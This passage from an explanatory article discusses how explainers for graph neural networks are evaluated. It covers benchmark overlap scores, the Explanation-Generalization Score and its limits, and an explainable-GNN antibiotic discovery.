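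This is closer to a test of faithfulness, because a good explainer should give different explanations for the two models even though the motif stays the same. The biased model still has no exact reference, because it might use the base, the motif or a mixture.

The two-nitro network is hand-built, so we know every calculation it performs and that it ignores the carbon atoms. This is enough to reject a mask that marks only carbon, but not to choose between a mask that marks one nitro group and one that marks two.

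### How much the model changes the result

If a reference fits one model better than another, a benchmark that tests explainers on a single model may reward the explainer that happens to suit that model. To address this problem, Longa and colleagues tested twelve explainers on eight GNN architectures and six datasets, which covered both node labels and graph labels. Most earlier comparisons had used a single architecture, and the largest had used four. They examined separately how the architecture, the explainer and the type of problem affect the explanations.

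*AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, published in May 2026, shows why these need separating. The table lists its average node IoU scores on BA-2Motifs. SHAPExplainer is the paper's own method for models that compare parts of the input with learned patterns, including the last three models in the table.

| Model | Accuracy | GNNExplainer | Integrated Gradients | Shapley sampling | SHAPExplainer |
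|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 99.6% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.41 | – |
| GAT | 92.4% | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.24 | – |
| ProtGNN | 100% | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| KerGNN | 99.4% | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| xGKN | 100% | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

Integrated Gradients scores 0.50 with GIN and 0.10 with xGKN, although both models classify almost every graph correctly. Scores also vary between explainers on the same model. With xGKN, SHAPExplainer scores 0.50, while the other three explainers score below 0.20, the score for marking every node.

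The best scores are only 0.50. This could mean that the explainers are poor, or that the models use part of a motif and treat one class as the default, as in the triangle example. IoU can't distinguish between these possibilities. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because the cutoff in each experiment was chosen to maximise the overlap with the reference.

On MUTAG, the overlap was higher, mostly between 0.65 and 0.80, but accuracy was lower, at about 76% to 89%. The higher overlap doesn't necessarily mean better explanations, because if the reference covers three-quarters of a typical molecule, marking every atom gives an overlap of 0.75. Comparing these scores with those of Zhang and colleagues is also risky, because the two papers use different datasets under the name MUTAG.

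*AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* also tests explanations without a reference. Models with interpretable parts did not reliably have better explanations. GIN, an ordinary GNN, did better than GAT, whose attention weights are supposed to make it easier to interpret. For the models with learned patterns, repeated explanations often disagreed, especially on real data, and altering the patterns had little effect on the explanations. The models may therefore depend less on those patterns than their design suggests.

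The July 2026 framework from Nerini and colleagues doesn't use reference masks. It measures whether removing the top-ranked parts changes the model's output faster than removing random parts. It also measures speed, repeatability and the number of changes needed to alter the prediction. After about two million explanations, Nerini and colleagues recommend Input×Gradient, a quick method that multiplies each input value by the rate at which the output changes with it. But the experiments cover only predictions of labels and numerical values for nodes and edges, not whole graphs, so the recommendation is at most a starting point for molecules.

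### Training new models with the masks

Zhang and colleagues (February 2026) propose a way to evaluate explainers when no reference mask exists. They argue that if a mask marks the real cause of the label, a model that focuses on the marked part should do better on unfamiliar graphs. For example, a correlation that holds for small molecules may fail for large ones, but a nitro group should remain a cause of mutagenicity in both.

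The test sorts each dataset by a property such as molecular weight and divides it into quarters. A GNN is trained on one quarter, and an explainer scores the nodes in its graphs. The procedure keeps the highest-scoring 30% of nodes in each graph and finds the connected pattern that appears most often among them. It then marks every occurrence of this pattern in the positive graphs.

A new GNN then trains with a penalty for responding to unmarked nodes:

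$$-\sum_c y_c \log \hat y_c \;+\; \lambda \sum_v \Big(a_v \sum_c \nabla_v \log \hat y_c\Big)^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary prediction loss, with $y_c$ for the true label and $\hat y_c$ for the predicted probability of class $c$. In the second term, $a_v$ is 1 for an unmarked node and 0 for a marked one, and $\nabla_v$ measures how the output responds to a small change in the node's features. The penalty discourages the model from using the features of unmarked nodes. Those nodes stay in the graph, so their edges can still influence the prediction.

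The Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) compares the new model with a baseline trained without the penalty. With $\text{Perf}_{\text{OOD}}$ for accuracy on the other quarters, averaged over the classes so that each counts equally,

$$\text{EGS}(E) = \frac{\text{Perf}_{\text{OOD}}(\text{guided by } E) - \text{Perf}_{\text{OOD}}(\text{baseline})}{\text{Perf}_{\text{OOD}}(\text{baseline})} \times 100\%.$$

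If the baseline gets 80% and the guided model gets 84%, the explainer's EGS is 5.

The experiments covered 280 combinations of dataset, quarter and training sample, drawn from TRIANGLE, PENTAGON, MUTAG and the fluoride-carbonyl dataset. For each combination and each of four architectures, Zhang and colleagues trained a baseline, a model guided by the reference masks and a model guided by each of eight explainers, for a total of 11,200 models (280 × 4 × 10).

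The score has no basis unless the reference masks improve generalisation, so those masks were tested first. The table shows some of their EGS values for GAT models.

| Dataset and property | Lowest quarter | Second | Third | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIANGLE, number of motifs | 3.59 | 3.41 | 3.06 | 10.58 |
| PENTAGON, number of motifs | 1.42 | 3.35 | 4.55 | 7.76 |
| Fluoride-carbonyl, weight | 0.49 | 0.70 | 3.27 | 5.04 |
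| MUTAG, weight | 10.35 | 5.95 | 2.73 | 7.22 |
| MUTAG, rotatable bonds | 3.97 | 4.62 | 3.72 | 0.01 |

All the values are positive, but each is the best of three comparisons with other quarters, which biases them upwards. If guidance had no effect and the three measured gains varied independently around zero with a standard deviation of 2, the best of them would average about 1.7. The larger gains are too big to be explained this way, but several of the small ones could be noise.

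The explainers did worse than the reference masks. With MUTAG divided by weight, most explainers had positive scores, but Input×Gradient was negative for two of the four quarters. With TRIANGLE divided by the number of motifs, many explainers scored exactly zero. Their most common pattern was a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere, so the procedure marked every node. The penalty therefore had no effect, and the guided model was the same as the baseline.

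Those zeros reflect the procedure more than the explainers. An explainer might have marked triangles correctly in some graphs, but the conversion to a single common pattern would have discarded that. Removing an edge from a triangle leaves a path of three nodes, so such a path can't separate the two classes.

### Does a helpful mask explain the old model?

The EGS assumes that the explainer whose masks help a new model generalise best explains the old model. This assumption can fail even when the experiment works perfectly.

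Suppose the original model was trained on light molecules and learned to recognise mutagenicity from fused rings. A faithful explainer marks the rings. A new model guided towards rings does badly on heavier molecules, where rings no longer predict mutagenicity, so the explainer gets a negative EGS. Another explainer ignores the original model and always marks nitro groups. Its masks help a new model, so it gets a high EGS even though it is wrong about what the original model did.

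The assumption would hold here if the original model used nitro groups, but to know that, we would already need a trustworthy explanation of the model. Like the retraining in GInX-Eval, the EGS examines a different model from the one that made the prediction. It is evidence about the second question, what causes the label, and Zhang and colleagues describe their aim as finding the true causes, but it shouldn't replace a test of faithfulness.

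The evidence for the causal reading is also incomplete. The experiments show that causal masks often improve generalisation, but the score assumes the reverse, that masks which improve generalisation are causal. The penalty could also help simply by making a model less sensitive to its input. Random masks would test this, but none of the ten training conditions uses them.

Reference masks also scored badly for GIN models on the fluoride-carbonyl dataset, where guidance from them gave a negative EGS in the two heaviest quarters. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the chemical annotations may be incomplete or that the guidance may not suit GIN. If the second explanation is right, whether a mask looks causal can depend on the architecture that learns from it.

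Finally, the EGS measures one pattern per explainer, not the mask for a particular molecule. In the two-nitro example, an explainer that marks the left group and one that marks both could easily end up with the same pattern, a nitro group. The procedure would then mark both groups for both explainers, and they would get the same EGS despite their different explanations.

### A sufficient substructure and a new class of antibiotics

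When the aim is to learn about the world, the strongest check is to test the explanation in the world. *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (Wong, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) did this for predictions about antibiotics.

Researchers measured the antibiotic activity and the toxicity to human cells of 39,312 compounds. They trained groups of GNNs on the results and applied them to 12,076,365 other compounds. For those with high predicted activity and low predicted toxicity, they looked for a "rationale", a substructure that kept a high predicted antibiotic score on its own. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* reports that they used Monte Carlo tree search, which SubgraphX also uses.

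Wong and colleagues grouped candidate compounds by their rationales and tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. Those that worked against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* came disproportionately from these groups. One group was effective against methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* (MRSA) and vancomycin-resistant enterococci, both of which resist standard antibiotics. It also reduced MRSA counts in mice with skin and thigh infections.

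The definition of an explanation mattered here because a chemist can use a sufficient substructure to decide what to look for in other molecules, but might not be able to use a necessary one this way. In the two-nitro example, one N–O bond from each group would describe a chemical family poorly. Redundancy is also less of a problem for this purpose, because either of two sufficient substructures could lead to a useful class.

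Sufficiency alone doesn't guarantee that the rest of the class will work. The model scored each rationale in isolation, but other members of the class surround it with atoms that the original molecule may have lacked. Even a prime implicant explanation covers only the surroundings found in the original graph. Wong and colleagues filled this gap for the compounds they tested in the laboratory. The tests didn't show whether the GNNs had relied on the same substructures when scoring the whole molecules, but the search for an antibiotic didn't require knowing that.
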